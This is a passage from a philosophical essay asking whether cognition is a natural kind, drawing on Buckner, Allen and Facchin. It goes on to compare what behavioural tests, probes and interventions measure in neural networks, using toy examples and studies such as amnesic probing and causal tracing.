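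But the description also fits much simpler systems. Some file-compression programs record which characters have followed which, and use these records to predict the next character. They adapt quickly, their predictions depend on context, and an unexpected character takes up more space in the compressed file. Buckner can exclude these programs because they lack most of the eight forms of flexibility. But they do encode relations, so encoding relations can't fully explain why the eight forms occur together. The mechanism needs a description detailed enough to explain the cluster but general enough to cover both a brain and a transformer. Whether such a description exists is partly an empirical question, which studies comparing the mechanisms of networks and brains can help answer.

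Even within the transformer, the eight capacities might occur together for a different reason. People who have all eight wrote most of its training text, and training might have produced each capacity separately. An experimenter could test this by disabling the components the network uses to order objects and checking whether it also gets worse at reversals and at judging sameness. Hippocampal damage in animals provides the comparison. If the capacities fail independently, Buckner's theory gives little reason to treat them as one kind in the network, even if they always appear together in its behaviour.

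### How much alike is enough?

The theory depends on a way to tell when two mechanisms are of the same type. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention partly determines this, as well as which mechanism defines a kind and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Attention and the hippocampus are the same type of mechanism if we describe both as relating stimuli to one another, but different types if we describe them in terms of matrix multiplication and synapses.

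Craver also raises a regress. On Boyd's account, liver cells in two people belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties in each person. But then we need to explain why those two mechanisms are the same kind. Appealing to a further mechanism repeats the problem, and appealing to similar parts and activities requires an account of what makes those similar. Sometimes we can choose a level of detail based on what we want to explain. The conductivity of metals depends on their outer electrons, so we can ignore many differences between their nuclei. Choosing a level is harder with cognition, because the list of capacities to be explained is open to revision.

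Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, finds that the cluster account is indefinite in three ways. It requires the members of a kind to share a "large" number of properties, but it doesn't specify how many, how specific those properties must be, or how finely to distinguish mechanisms. Taylor illustrates this with a dispute over concepts between Edouard Machery and Daniel Weiskopf. Weiskopf argues that all concepts can combine, as WOODEN and SPOON do, and that this helps make them a kind. Machery replies that different sorts of concept probably combine by different processes. Both accept that concepts combine, but they disagree about how alike the processes have to be. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts are a natural kind, and says the same of emotions.

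The same could be true of cognition. If so, nobody could establish that cognition is a natural kind or that it isn't one (premise 4). Marco Facchin raises a similar objection, that clusters leave borderline cases open. But a category can be useful even if its boundaries are vague. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the objections to Boyd's account should not deter philosophers from applying it to diseases, whose symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis come from a shared pathology. Doctors often know much about that pathology, whereas the mechanism is the least certain part of Buckner's theory.

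### Kinds without a single mechanism

One response is to drop the requirement for a homeostatic mechanism. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that such a mechanism is neither sufficient for a kind nor always necessary. The thermostat in his guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep the temperature steady if the wiring is faulty. An up quark has a fixed charge and spin, though no mechanism seems to hold these properties together. He thinks inference depends on the properties being stably clustered, whatever the reason.

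On Slater's account, the properties in a stable cluster are like a clique of friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the others are probably there too. A cluster is stable if, for many smaller groups of its properties, a thing that has the smaller group probably has a good many of the whole cluster. This must also remain true under a range of hypothetical changes that are consistent with the laws of nature and matter to the science in question. Doctors, for example, can rely on the generalisation that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A. It could easily have been false if a slightly different group had crossed from Siberia thousands of years ago, but that possibility doesn't affect how doctors treat a patient.

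On Slater's account, a network could therefore belong to the kind if it has the capacities but lacks the brain's mechanism. Networks and animals can belong to one kind if, in both, passing three or four of Buckner's tests makes a system likely to pass the rest, and if this pattern holds under changes such as rewording the questions. But a cluster of only capacities gives us no reason to expect that a direction found by a probe in one member will exist in another. Cognition could then be a natural kind, and premise 4 false, even if behavioural tests and probes study different things.

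Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, explains natural kinds by causal relations between properties, but doesn't require a single mechanism. On this account, a kind has core properties that, in suitable conditions, cause many others. The core properties of gold are its atomic number and a narrow range of mass numbers. They produce the properties of single atoms and, when enough atoms come together, the density and melting point of the metal. Khalidi also imagines a billionaire who has a factory make identical widgets on a whim. The widgets share a size, weight and material, but they are not a natural kind because these properties don't cause one another or reliably lead to anything further.

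On this account, a transformer would belong with animals if the same core properties produced flexible behaviour in both. The ability to encode relations might be one such property, if someone could define it narrowly enough to exclude the compression programs. If training had instilled each capacity separately, the transformer would be more like a widget, because its capacities would have a common origin but no common core. Interventions are well suited to telling these possibilities apart because they can show whether changing a supposed core property changes the others.

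Figdor (2023), in *Muhammad Ali Khalidi's Cognitive Ontology*, a review of his later book, objects that Khalidi gives no principled rule for which causal networks count as kinds. She also thinks that some of the links he calls causal are conceptual. For example, he says that being easily triggered causes a trait to be unlearned, but both properties describe how little experience it takes to acquire the trait. Buckner's list may have a similar problem. Putting stimuli in order already involves learning relations between them, so his fourth and seventh forms of flexibility might correlate because of how he defines them.

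Weiskopf loosens the connection with mechanisms further. *Functional kinds* (Buckner, 2015) describes his view that the natural kinds of psychology are the functional properties that appear in many successful models of cognition, even if they don't correspond to any identifiable part of the underlying mechanism. A short-term memory store could be a kind if models of arithmetic, reading and list learning all needed one, even if no region of the brain was the store. A transformer could have one too, if models with such a store explained its behaviour equally well. Of the three alternatives, this view most readily includes networks, but the kinds it supports are components of cognition, so it doesn't follow that cognition as a whole is a kind.

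Buckner objects that functional models lose explanatory power when they leave out the mechanism, because they yield false predictions, or none, about what would happen if the system were different. A model of the memory store may predict which words a person forgets but not what happens after an injury. Weiskopf's defenders could say that such questions lie outside the model's purpose, but Buckner thinks this makes it too easy to dismiss disagreement. Weiskopf's defenders can also reply that if brains and networks both have a store, we have learned that many differences in mechanism don't affect it. That would be useful to know, but a researcher couldn't use it to work out which activations to change.

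## The case that cognition is not one kind

In the 1950s, much of what we now call cognitive science was called "computer simulation". The name "cognitive studies" took hold in the early 1960s, and "cognitive science" by the mid-1970s. Gough, drawing on Margaret Boden's history of the field, points out that psychologists then defined cognition to exclude emotion, although the field's founders did not want to leave it out. The founders wanted a word that sounded less redundant than "mental" and marked a contrast with behaviourism, the older programme of explaining animal and human behaviour by stimuli and responses.

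This history gives us no particular reason to expect that everything called "cognition" forms one natural kind, though a word adopted for such reasons can still name one. Chemists named oxygen after a mistaken theory of acids, and oxygen is a natural kind. Colin Allen thinks that cognitive scientists don't need to know what cognition is, and Marco Facchin thinks that they can't know for now.

### An umbrella term

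Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, resists treating cognition as a well-defined natural kind. His argument has three premises:

1. Experiments and models in cognitive science are nearly always about particular capacities, such as learning, memory or decision-making. "Cognition" is an umbrella term for these.
2. A science can prosper without a definition of its most general term, as biology does without a definition of life.
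3. Cognitive scientists keep finding that their models apply to unexpected systems, so a definition adopted in advance is likely to exclude things worth studying.

He concludes that nothing that scientists or philosophers should care about depends on defining cognition.

One of his unexpected systems is a bacterium. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, investigated how *Salmonella typhimurium* moves towards chemicals that attract it, such as the amino acid serine. The bacterium swims in fairly straight lines, and occasionally tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It would have difficulty steering by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, because it is only two thousandths of a millimetre long, and in a gradient that it can easily follow, those concentrations differ by 1 part in 10,000. When the chemical is scarce, there might be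 only 60 molecules near each end, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 8.

The alternative is that the bacterium compares the concentration now with the concentration a little earlier. To test this, Macnab and Koshland built a device that mixed bacteria into a new solution in about a fifth of a second. The concentration was then the same everywhere, so a bacterium that compared its two ends would detect no difference and swim normally. When the serine concentration rose from zero to 0.76 millimoles per litre, the bacteria swam more smoothly than usual, and after some increases they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. When it fell from 1 to 0.24, they tumbled and changed direction constantly, and recovered after about 12 seconds. Mixing without changing the concentration had no effect, and bacteria left in weak or strong solutions swam at about the same speed.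 In a blind test, two observers each identified all 15 cases correctly from the bacteria's movement.

The bacterium therefore uses information about the past. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so it spends more time travelling in good directions. Macnab and Koshland calculated that a memory lasting one minute would let it compare places about two millimetres apart, a thousand times its own length, and that it would then need to detect a difference of only 1 part in 10. They also suggested a possible chemical mechanism, in which serine activates one enzyme quickly and another slowly. The activity of the fast enzyme would then reflect the present concentration, and that of the slow one would reflect the past. If the fast enzyme makes a substance that keeps the bacterium's flagella working together, and the slow enzyme breaks it down, the substance will build up whenever serine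 is increasing.

Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in quotation marks when describing bacteria, and left open whether the resemblance to nervous systems was purely formal. Allen notes that later biologists dropped the quotation marks, and that the molecules bacteria use to sense chemicals are related to receptors that neurons use in learning. He concludes that there is no sharp line between genuine and merely metaphorical cognition. He thinks philosophers who insist on one are relying on intuitions about consciousness or meaning that they can't explain.

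The experiment is good support for his third premise, because a definition of memory that required a brain might have discouraged biologists from looking for it in bacteria. Its implications for kinds are less clear. A machine could also compare present and past temperatures by using two thermometers, one of them wrapped in a blanket. If that is memory, findings about it will tell us very little about how people remember birthdays. But if bacteria and neurons do use related molecules for related purposes, that is some evidence for a kind broad enough to include both.

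### What biology does without

Allen compares "cognition" with both "fish" and "life". Biologists who classify animals by descent don't count fish as a proper group, because the group leaves out the land animals that descended from fish. Fish also vary in their traits. Most have scales but some don't, some are warm-blooded, and a few nourish their young through a placenta. Ichthyologists study them as a group anyway. Biologists likewise study viruses with the techniques they use on cells, whether or not viruses are alive.

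These examples show that a science can manage without defining a category, but they don't show that the category isn't a natural kind. One of Allen's own examples is gold, which people investigated successfully with only a rough description of it as a soft yellow metal, though it was a natural kind the whole time. Researchers have studied both gold and fish without definitions, so the lack of a definition in cognitive science doesn't tell us which of the two cognition resembles.

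Common descent lets biologists generalise about living things without first defining life, but it does not support generalising from animals to neural networks. Findings about bacteria can apply to elephants because all known cells inherited much of the same machinery, including most of the genetic code, from a common ancestor. Psychologists who compare monkeys with people can also appeal to common descent. Neural networks share no ancestor with animals, and training on human text passes on patterns of behaviour but not the machinery that produced them. Applying findings about animals to networks therefore needs another justification, and the claim that both are cases of cognition will serve only if cognition is projectible. The search for life on other planets might be a closer comparison, because it requires scientists to decide which features of life on Earth to look for.

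Allen's first premise is largely right, although he allows one exception. Some researchers build "cognitive architectures", computer models that combine several capacities. He replies that they start from models of particular capacities and join them together, without consulting any definition of cognition. But if one mechanism turned out to explain problem-solving, learning and memory, they would have found evidence for a broad kind without looking for one. Allen himself cites an experiment by Thomas Hills and colleagues that connects foraging and memory. People first searched a space for resources that were either clumped or scattered, and the arrangement affected how long they later kept searching their own memories. We wouldn't expect this result if the two capacities had little in common.

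Allen also considers Buckner's proposal that cognitive capacities form a cluster. He says they may, but perhaps for no deeper reason than that radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable mirrors go together in cars. This comparison is a problem for Buckner's evidence. A flat battery disables both the radio and the fuel injection, but studying fuel injection wouldn't teach anyone how a radio works. Damage to the hippocampus might similarly impair several capacities because they depend on a common resource, even if they work in quite different ways. Evidence from correlations between abilities is open to the same objection. Allen raises this only as a possibility, and gives no evidence that the brain is organised like a car. His main objection to the cluster theory is that it wouldn't help anyone decide what to investigate next.

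Allen calls his position "relaxed pluralism", which lets researchers choose their subjects in ways that imply conflicting verdicts about what is cognitive, as long as they are rigorous about their models. For example, when a honeybee colony chooses a nest site, the bees that support one site inhibit those that support another. Scientists use similar models for groups of neurons that compete to determine a choice. Allen therefore thinks that calling both processes decision-making is more than a metaphor.

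He accepts that a pluralist should explain why a field with such conflicting classifications holds together, but leaves most of that explanation for later. Suhler and Kavanagh, in *Does Cognitive Science Need a 'Mark of the Cognitive'?*, suggest part of an answer. They argue that a concept as general as cognition is valuable mainly for prompting useful associations, and less for sorting things into categories or drawing deductions. This could explain why it is useful to have one word that makes a neuroscientist think of bees. It wouldn't justify inferring what a probe will find in a network from how the network behaves.

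### Definitions that exclude one another

In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin (2023) identifies three things people want from a mark of the cognitive. It should pick out all and only cognitive things, which would settle whether plants and bacteria qualify. It should show which research traditions (a group's shared assumptions, models and experimental methods) are worth pursuing. And it should determine which disciplines belong to cognitive science, so that researchers don't waste money and effort on the wrong collaborations.

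His argument that no definition can meet these requirements at present runs as follows:

1. Researchers have to discover what cognition is, because a definition they merely stipulated would not meet the requirements.
2. The place to discover it is cognitive science, which consists of competing traditions.
3. Some of these traditions imply definitions that contradict one another.
4. Researchers have no principled reason to prefer one of these definitions to the rest.

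The contradictions in his third premise are fairly stark. Some traditions treat cognition as independent of the environment in an important sense, while ecological psychologists hold that it essentially depends on the environment. Classical cognitive scientists think cognition is computation, but enactivists, who start from how a living body interacts with its surroundings, deny this. Joining all the definitions with "or" would not help us choose which tradition to pursue, because the combined definition would fit them all.

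The fourth premise needs the most support. Facchin considers whether evidence, argument or time could settle the matter, and finds problems with each.

Facchin argues that evidence is of limited use because researchers disagree about what counts as evidence concerning cognition. They may accept that an experiment happened as reported and still deny that it was about cognition. Even when they agree that a finding is relevant, they can often describe it in different terms. For example, opponents of mental representation accept that animals have internal states that track their surroundings and affect what they do, but deny that these states represent anything. Facchin thinks we can't resolve this disagreement by looking inside the system.

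As for argument, he observes that Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism did not eliminate it, and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's mathematical criticism of early neural networks did not end research on them. If arguments this strong did not end a tradition, weaker ones are unlikely to eliminate all but one. Even a single surviving tradition might contain several definitions, because researchers in its different disciplines have different aims. Microbiologists tend to favour generous definitions that cover the organisms they study, while roboticists favour stricter ones because they know that very simple machines can behave skilfully.

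Facchin's example of a divided tradition is active inference, which models an organism as acting to bring about the sensory states it expects if it is to keep existing. Within this tradition, Corcoran and colleagues (2020) hold that a cognitive system must be able to consider what would happen in circumstances other than its present ones, which many living things can't do. Kiverstein and Sims (2021), who also work within it, require only a form of anticipation, roughly the selection of actions likely to lead to fewer surprises. Gough reports that they find this even in the bacterium *E. coli*, which prepares for some changes before they happen. The two definitions differ on which organisms are cognitive and on whether all of biology belongs to cognitive science.

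The remaining option is to wait for one tradition to win or for several to merge. Facchin doesn't rule this out, and he mentions attempts to reconcile computational and enactivist views. But he sees little reason to expect it, since traditions rarely disappear and contradictory ones can't merge unless at least one is revised. He adds that waiting makes sense only if cognitive science can proceed without a mark of the cognitive, in which case there is little reason to search for one now.

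### What the disagreement shows

Facchin sets too high a standard when he asks whether an argument can drive a tradition to extinction. He grants that Chomsky changed the way many researchers worked. A definition could be well supported even if a few people kept rejecting it, as some people do the theory of evolution. His other historical example also suggests that evidence matters more than he allows. Minsky and Papert's proofs concerned networks with a very simple structure, and the tradition recovered partly because researchers learned to train more complex ones. Researchers had good reasons both for their earlier doubts and for changing their minds.

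The two sides of the dispute within active inference may disagree less than they seem to, since each can accept that the capacity the other calls cognition exists. If they mean the same thing by "cognition", at least one of them is wrong about it, and we may not yet know which. If they are using the word for two different capacities, they could both be right, but then "cognition" is being used as an umbrella term, as Allen says. If animals that can consider hypothetical situations turned out to have many other abilities that bacteria lack, and these abilities had a common cause, that would be a reason to draw the line where Corcoran and colleagues draw it.

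Disagreement among scientists is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether metals were simple substances or contained phlogiston, a supposed element of fire, but metals had similar arrangements of electrons all along. Facchin denies that his argument shows there is no mark of the cognitive, and he lists other possible explanations for the failure to find one, such as the complexity of cognition and the youth of psychology. He also declines to say whether cognition has a sharp boundary that we haven't located or no sharp boundary at all.

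He explicitly takes no position on whether cluster theories such as Buckner's will succeed. Their borderline cases keep them from meeting his three requirements, but he regards them as a different project with different aims. A natural kind need not meet those requirements. The concept of a metal, for example, doesn't help chemists choose which theories to pursue.

Part of his argument does carry over, though. Buckner took his provisional list from people who study animal minds, and a botanist or a roboticist would begin with a different one. After revising their lists, they might all arrive at the same cluster, or they might arrive at several, each with its own mechanism, and someone would have to decide which to call cognition. Until researchers have tried this from more than one starting point, Buckner's list is a weak basis for assuming that there is one kind.

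More recent work shows little sign of agreement. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) observes that neither "cognition" nor "intelligence" has an agreed working definition, and that research on both has been productive anyway. It proposes that cognition concerns the algorithms that produce intelligence. By analogy, a computer's cognition would include its operating system and the way its circuits multiply numbers. This is much broader than the definitions designed to exclude pocket calculators. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) says that psychologists have historically stretched the concept to cover more and more species. It takes this practice to suggest that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures, if their parts are suitably arranged. *Cognition spaces* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on a general definition. It contrasts a continuous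 view, on which very simple systems already have rudimentary forms of learning and control, with a discontinuous view, on which cognitive systems fall into a finite number of separate groups.

### Emotions and concepts

Philosophers have made a stronger kind of case against other psychological categories. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), Paul Griffiths argued that emotion is not a natural kind. Some emotions, such as sudden fear, involve fast, stereotyped responses, including a characteristic facial expression, and can occur even when the person knows there is no danger. Others, such as guilt or jealousy, can last for months and affect long-term plans. He compared the category with "superlunary" objects, an old term for everything beyond the orbit of the moon. Those objects exist, but being beyond the moon gives them nothing else in common. Griffiths thought that a psychologist who generalises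 from fear to guilt makes a similar mistake.

Edouard Machery's *Doing without Concepts* (2009) makes a comparable argument about concepts. Psychologists had proposed that your concept of a dog stores the typical features of dogs, that it stores memories of particular dogs, or that it contains something like a small theory of why dogs are as they are. They treated these as rival accounts of one thing. Machery argued that people have all three kinds of representation and use them in different processes, and that findings about one seldom hold for the others. He recommended that psychologists stop using the word "concept" in their theories.

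Griffiths and Machery both use evidence about a category's members to argue that the category isn't projectible. Their evidence is open to dispute, and Taylor's worry about how similar the members of a kind have to be applies to both cases. But evidence of this sort is what a claim that something is not a kind needs. Neither Allen nor Facchin offers a comparable study of cognition as a whole, though Facchin gives examples of everyday categories that research has divided. Vision, for instance, seems to be one process but probably involves at least two, and psychologists now distinguish many forms of memory.

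A broad category can be a kind even when a narrower one inside it is not, so cognition could be a kind even if emotion, concepts and memory are each a mixture. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but both are silicates, and silicates are a good chemical grouping with a characteristic structure. To show that cognition isn't a kind, one would have to compare its forms directly and find that they share little beyond the features that led us to group them.

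### One intelligence or many

AI researchers also disagree about whether intelligence is one kind of thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides realism and pluralism. Realists hold that a single universal computational process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that they can't be compared on a common scale.

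Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where an animal can use landmarks instead. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer sees a common problem, because the ant was never trying to solve it.

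The same disagreement affects how researchers measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a realist measure, a weighted sum of a system's expected success in every possible environment. The weighting makes sense only if such different environments can be compared on one scale, which pluralists deny.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that these commitments lead researchers to interpret the same data in opposite ways. When the language model GPT-4 did well in many subjects, some saw an early form of general intelligence, while others saw a system that had absorbed enough statistical patterns from a very large body of text to do well. This resembles Facchin's point about evidence, but some of the disagreement is testable. Certain abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and realists took this as a sign of a real change in the models. Critics replied that marking each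 answer right or wrong can make gradual improvement look sudden. Researchers can check this by giving partial credit for the same answers.

Someone could reject realism about intelligence and still think cognition is a natural kind, because the realism that Oldenburg and colleagues describe is the more demanding claim. Metals form a kind although there is no ideal metal that the others resemble more or less closely. Buckner's cluster doesn't need a single algorithm or a ranking either. Relaxed pluralism about cognition also doesn't imply pluralism about intelligence. Allen encourages people to look for models that apply to both bee colonies and brains, whereas a pluralist who thinks each system makes sense only in its own setting would expect that search to fail. Oldenburg and colleagues also recognise intermediate positions. For example, a researcher may believe there is one underlying process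 but test each ability separately because nobody yet has a satisfactory general measure.

### What remains of premise 4

One premise of the argument against a common target for interpretability methods is that cognition is not a natural kind. Nobody has established this. Establishing it would take evidence like Griffiths's, showing that what we learn about some forms of cognition usually fails to hold for others. The evidence from animals, such as the correlations between several abilities across species, weakly suggests that cognition is a natural kind, although it may have the kind of explanation that Allen illustrates with cars.

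The case can still rest on a more modest premise, that nobody is now entitled to assume cognition is a natural kind. Cognitive scientists don't agree on what unites its instances, and Buckner's theory still lacks a confirmed mechanism. Researchers can reasonably test his view as a hypothesis, but they can't yet use it to justify applying a finding about one system, or one method, to another. Applying findings this way is hardest to justify for neural networks, because common descent can't support the inference.

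With this weaker version of premise 4, it follows at most that nobody may assume behavioural methods, probes and mechanistic interpretability have a common target just because people describe all three as studying cognition. It no longer follows that they have no common target. A researcher who claims that a behavioural test and a probe have revealed the same thing needs evidence about what each measured.

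## What behavioural tests, probes and interventions measure

A behavioural test, a probe and an intervention can estimate three different quantities, even when researchers apply them to the same network. Stating each quantity explicitly makes it easier to tell whether their results really conflict.

### Three quantities

Suppose a network turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), and produces an activation *a*(*x*) at a chosen place, such as layer 5 at the last token.

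A behavioural test estimates *f* on the inputs tested. The result is usually an average score, such as the share of questions for which *f*(*x*) is the right answer. The calculation does not use the activation *a*(*x*).

A probe concerns some property of the input, *z*(*x*), such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers choose a family of possible probes, for example all linear ones, and search it for the probe *g* whose guess *g*(*a*(*x*)) most often equals *z*(*x*). This gives:

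> decodability of *z* = the highest probability that *g*(*a*(*x*)) = *z*(*x*), for any *g* in the family

Decodability depends on the network, the family of probes and the choice of inputs. Measuring it doesn't involve the output *f*(*x*), unless the property is the network's own answer, as in Heinzerling and Inui's study of birth years.

An intervention replaces the activation with another value, *a*′, and lets the network compute the rest as usual. Write *f*(*x*; *a* := *a*′) for the output that results, and let *m* be some measure of an output, such as the probability it gives to "1902". Then:

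> effect = the average over inputs of *m*(*f*(*x*; *a* := *a*′)) − *m*(*f*(*x*))

The effect depends on *a*′, which might be zero, the activation from a different input, or the original activation shifted along some direction.

None of these quantities determines the others, and very small networks are enough to show why.

### Two small networks

Let the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be 0 or 1, so that there are four possible inputs, all equally common.

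In network A, one hidden unit copies *x*₁, another copies *x*₂, and the output equals the first unit's value. A probe on the second unit recovers *x*₂ with 100 per cent accuracy, yet replacing that unit's value never changes the output. A behavioural test can't detect the second unit, since a network without it would give the same outputs.

Conversely, intervening on a unit can change behaviour even when a probe can learn nothing about the input from it. If we add a third unit that always holds 1, and make the output the first unit multiplied by the third, the behaviour stays the same. A probe can't learn anything about the input from the third unit because its value never varies, but setting it to 0 makes every output 0 and reduces accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent.

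In network B, two hidden units both compute the same function, XOR, which is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 if they match. The output is the OR of the two units, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore equals XOR as well, and a probe on either unit finds XOR with 100 per cent accuracy. The interventions give mixed results:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Set one unit to 0 | Output correct for all 4 inputs |
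| Set both units to 0 | Output correct for 2 of 4 inputs |
| Set one unit to 1 | Output correct for 2 of 4 inputs |
| Give one unit the value it has on another input | Output as predicted for 12 of 16 pairs |

In the last row, the network runs on one input, but with one hidden unit set to the value it would have had on a second input. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, counting those that use the same input twice. If this unit alone carried XOR to the output, the output would always be the XOR of the second input. This prediction fails for the four pairs in which the first input has an XOR of 1 and the second has an XOR of 0, because the untouched unit still holds 1. It holds for the other 12. If the unit had no influence, the prediction would still hold for 8 pairs by coincidence, so 12 is halfway between no control and complete control.

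A researcher who only tried setting one unit to 0 would conclude that it plays no part, while a colleague who set it to 1 would conclude that it matters a great deal. Both measured correctly, but they measured the effects of different changes. (Swapping values between inputs is the usual test in causal abstraction, where researchers compare a network with a simple algorithm under matching interventions.)

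### Properties that a network holds but doesn't use

The wiring of a large network is hard to read directly, so experimenters need other ways to find out what a probe's accuracy means. A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this using ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, with 45 possible labels. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict those labels. ELMo's training contained no information about the random labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

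A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2 per cent of the real labels and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. The difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A more flexible probe, with its own hidden layer, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe was about as accurate on the real labels, but it could have got much of that accuracy by memorising. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

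Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same label, so the control doesn't much resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, instead of measuring accuracy. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we can't tell what a probe exploited, which doesn't show that the network lacks the property.

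Even a probe that passes such checks may find information that the network never uses, like *x*₂ in network A. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but whether tense had varied in the training data again made little difference.

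The same researchers trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance.

These experiments show that using a property would not have helped the network. The network might still have used it, since networks can learn to use properties that don't help, and finding out requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used from BERT's activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.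 For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
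| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech are easy to decode and important for prediction, since deleting them made BERT less accurate. When Elazar and colleagues gave the 45 part-of-speech labels back to BERT as an extra input and retrained its last step, it predicted 92.7 per cent of the words, compared with about 94 per cent before any deletion. This suggests that they had deleted little else that mattered. Phrase boundaries are also easy to decode, but deleting them did not reduce accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to importance, although six is too few to establish much.

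The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in the table. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries after all.

Interventions need controls as much as probes do. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method of deleting a property with two newer ones. In two of three cases, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property with the original method, so in those cases the method gave no evidence that the property mattered. The newer methods passed the same check.

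### Locating a fact and changing it

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, describes how researchers first locate the parts responsible for a behaviour and then change them. However, the best place to make a change may not be the place that a locating method picks out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found this with two kinds of intervention on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

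The method used to locate facts was causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. The model supposedly stores the fact in the layers that restore most of the probability.

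Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in this way. They also edited the facts with ROME, a method that alters the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. At layer 6, where users of ROME normally edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

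Part of the explanation may be that edits worked almost everywhere. The average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also makes a successful edit poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

The two interventions also measure different effects. Tracing restores an activation in a run damaged by noise, whereas editing permanently changes the weights of an undamaged model. Hase and colleagues made the tasks more alike by editing the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing results were then related to editing success, though the choice of layer still mattered much more.

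### Chameleon and BAGEL

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and interventions along the same directions in models trained on both images and text. The models were tested on text-only questions. Some described a walk and asked whether it ended where it began, and others asked for the value of a logical expression, such as "True and not False".

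For each model, Zhang and colleagues computed the average internal vector for text and for images, then scaled the difference between the two to length 1 to get a direction, *v*. They removed some or all of each activation's component along *v* by replacing the activation *h* with *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*, where α = 1 removes the component completely. For the matching probe, they trained a classifier to tell walk questions from logic questions using only one number from each activation, *h*·*v*.

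In the model Chameleon-7B, the probe and the intervention agreed. At layer 5, the probe was right every time, and deleting the direction reduced accuracy on the walks by 27.6 percentage points while raising it on logic by 5.6. BAGEL, another model, has one route for understanding images and another for generating them. On the understanding route, the probe was right 72.9 per cent of the time at layer 27, but deleting the direction did not particularly reduce accuracy on spatial questions. They came out 7.3 points better than the logic questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Deleting 16 directions at once reduced accuracy by 32.3 points on the control questions and by only 19.7 on the spatial ones.

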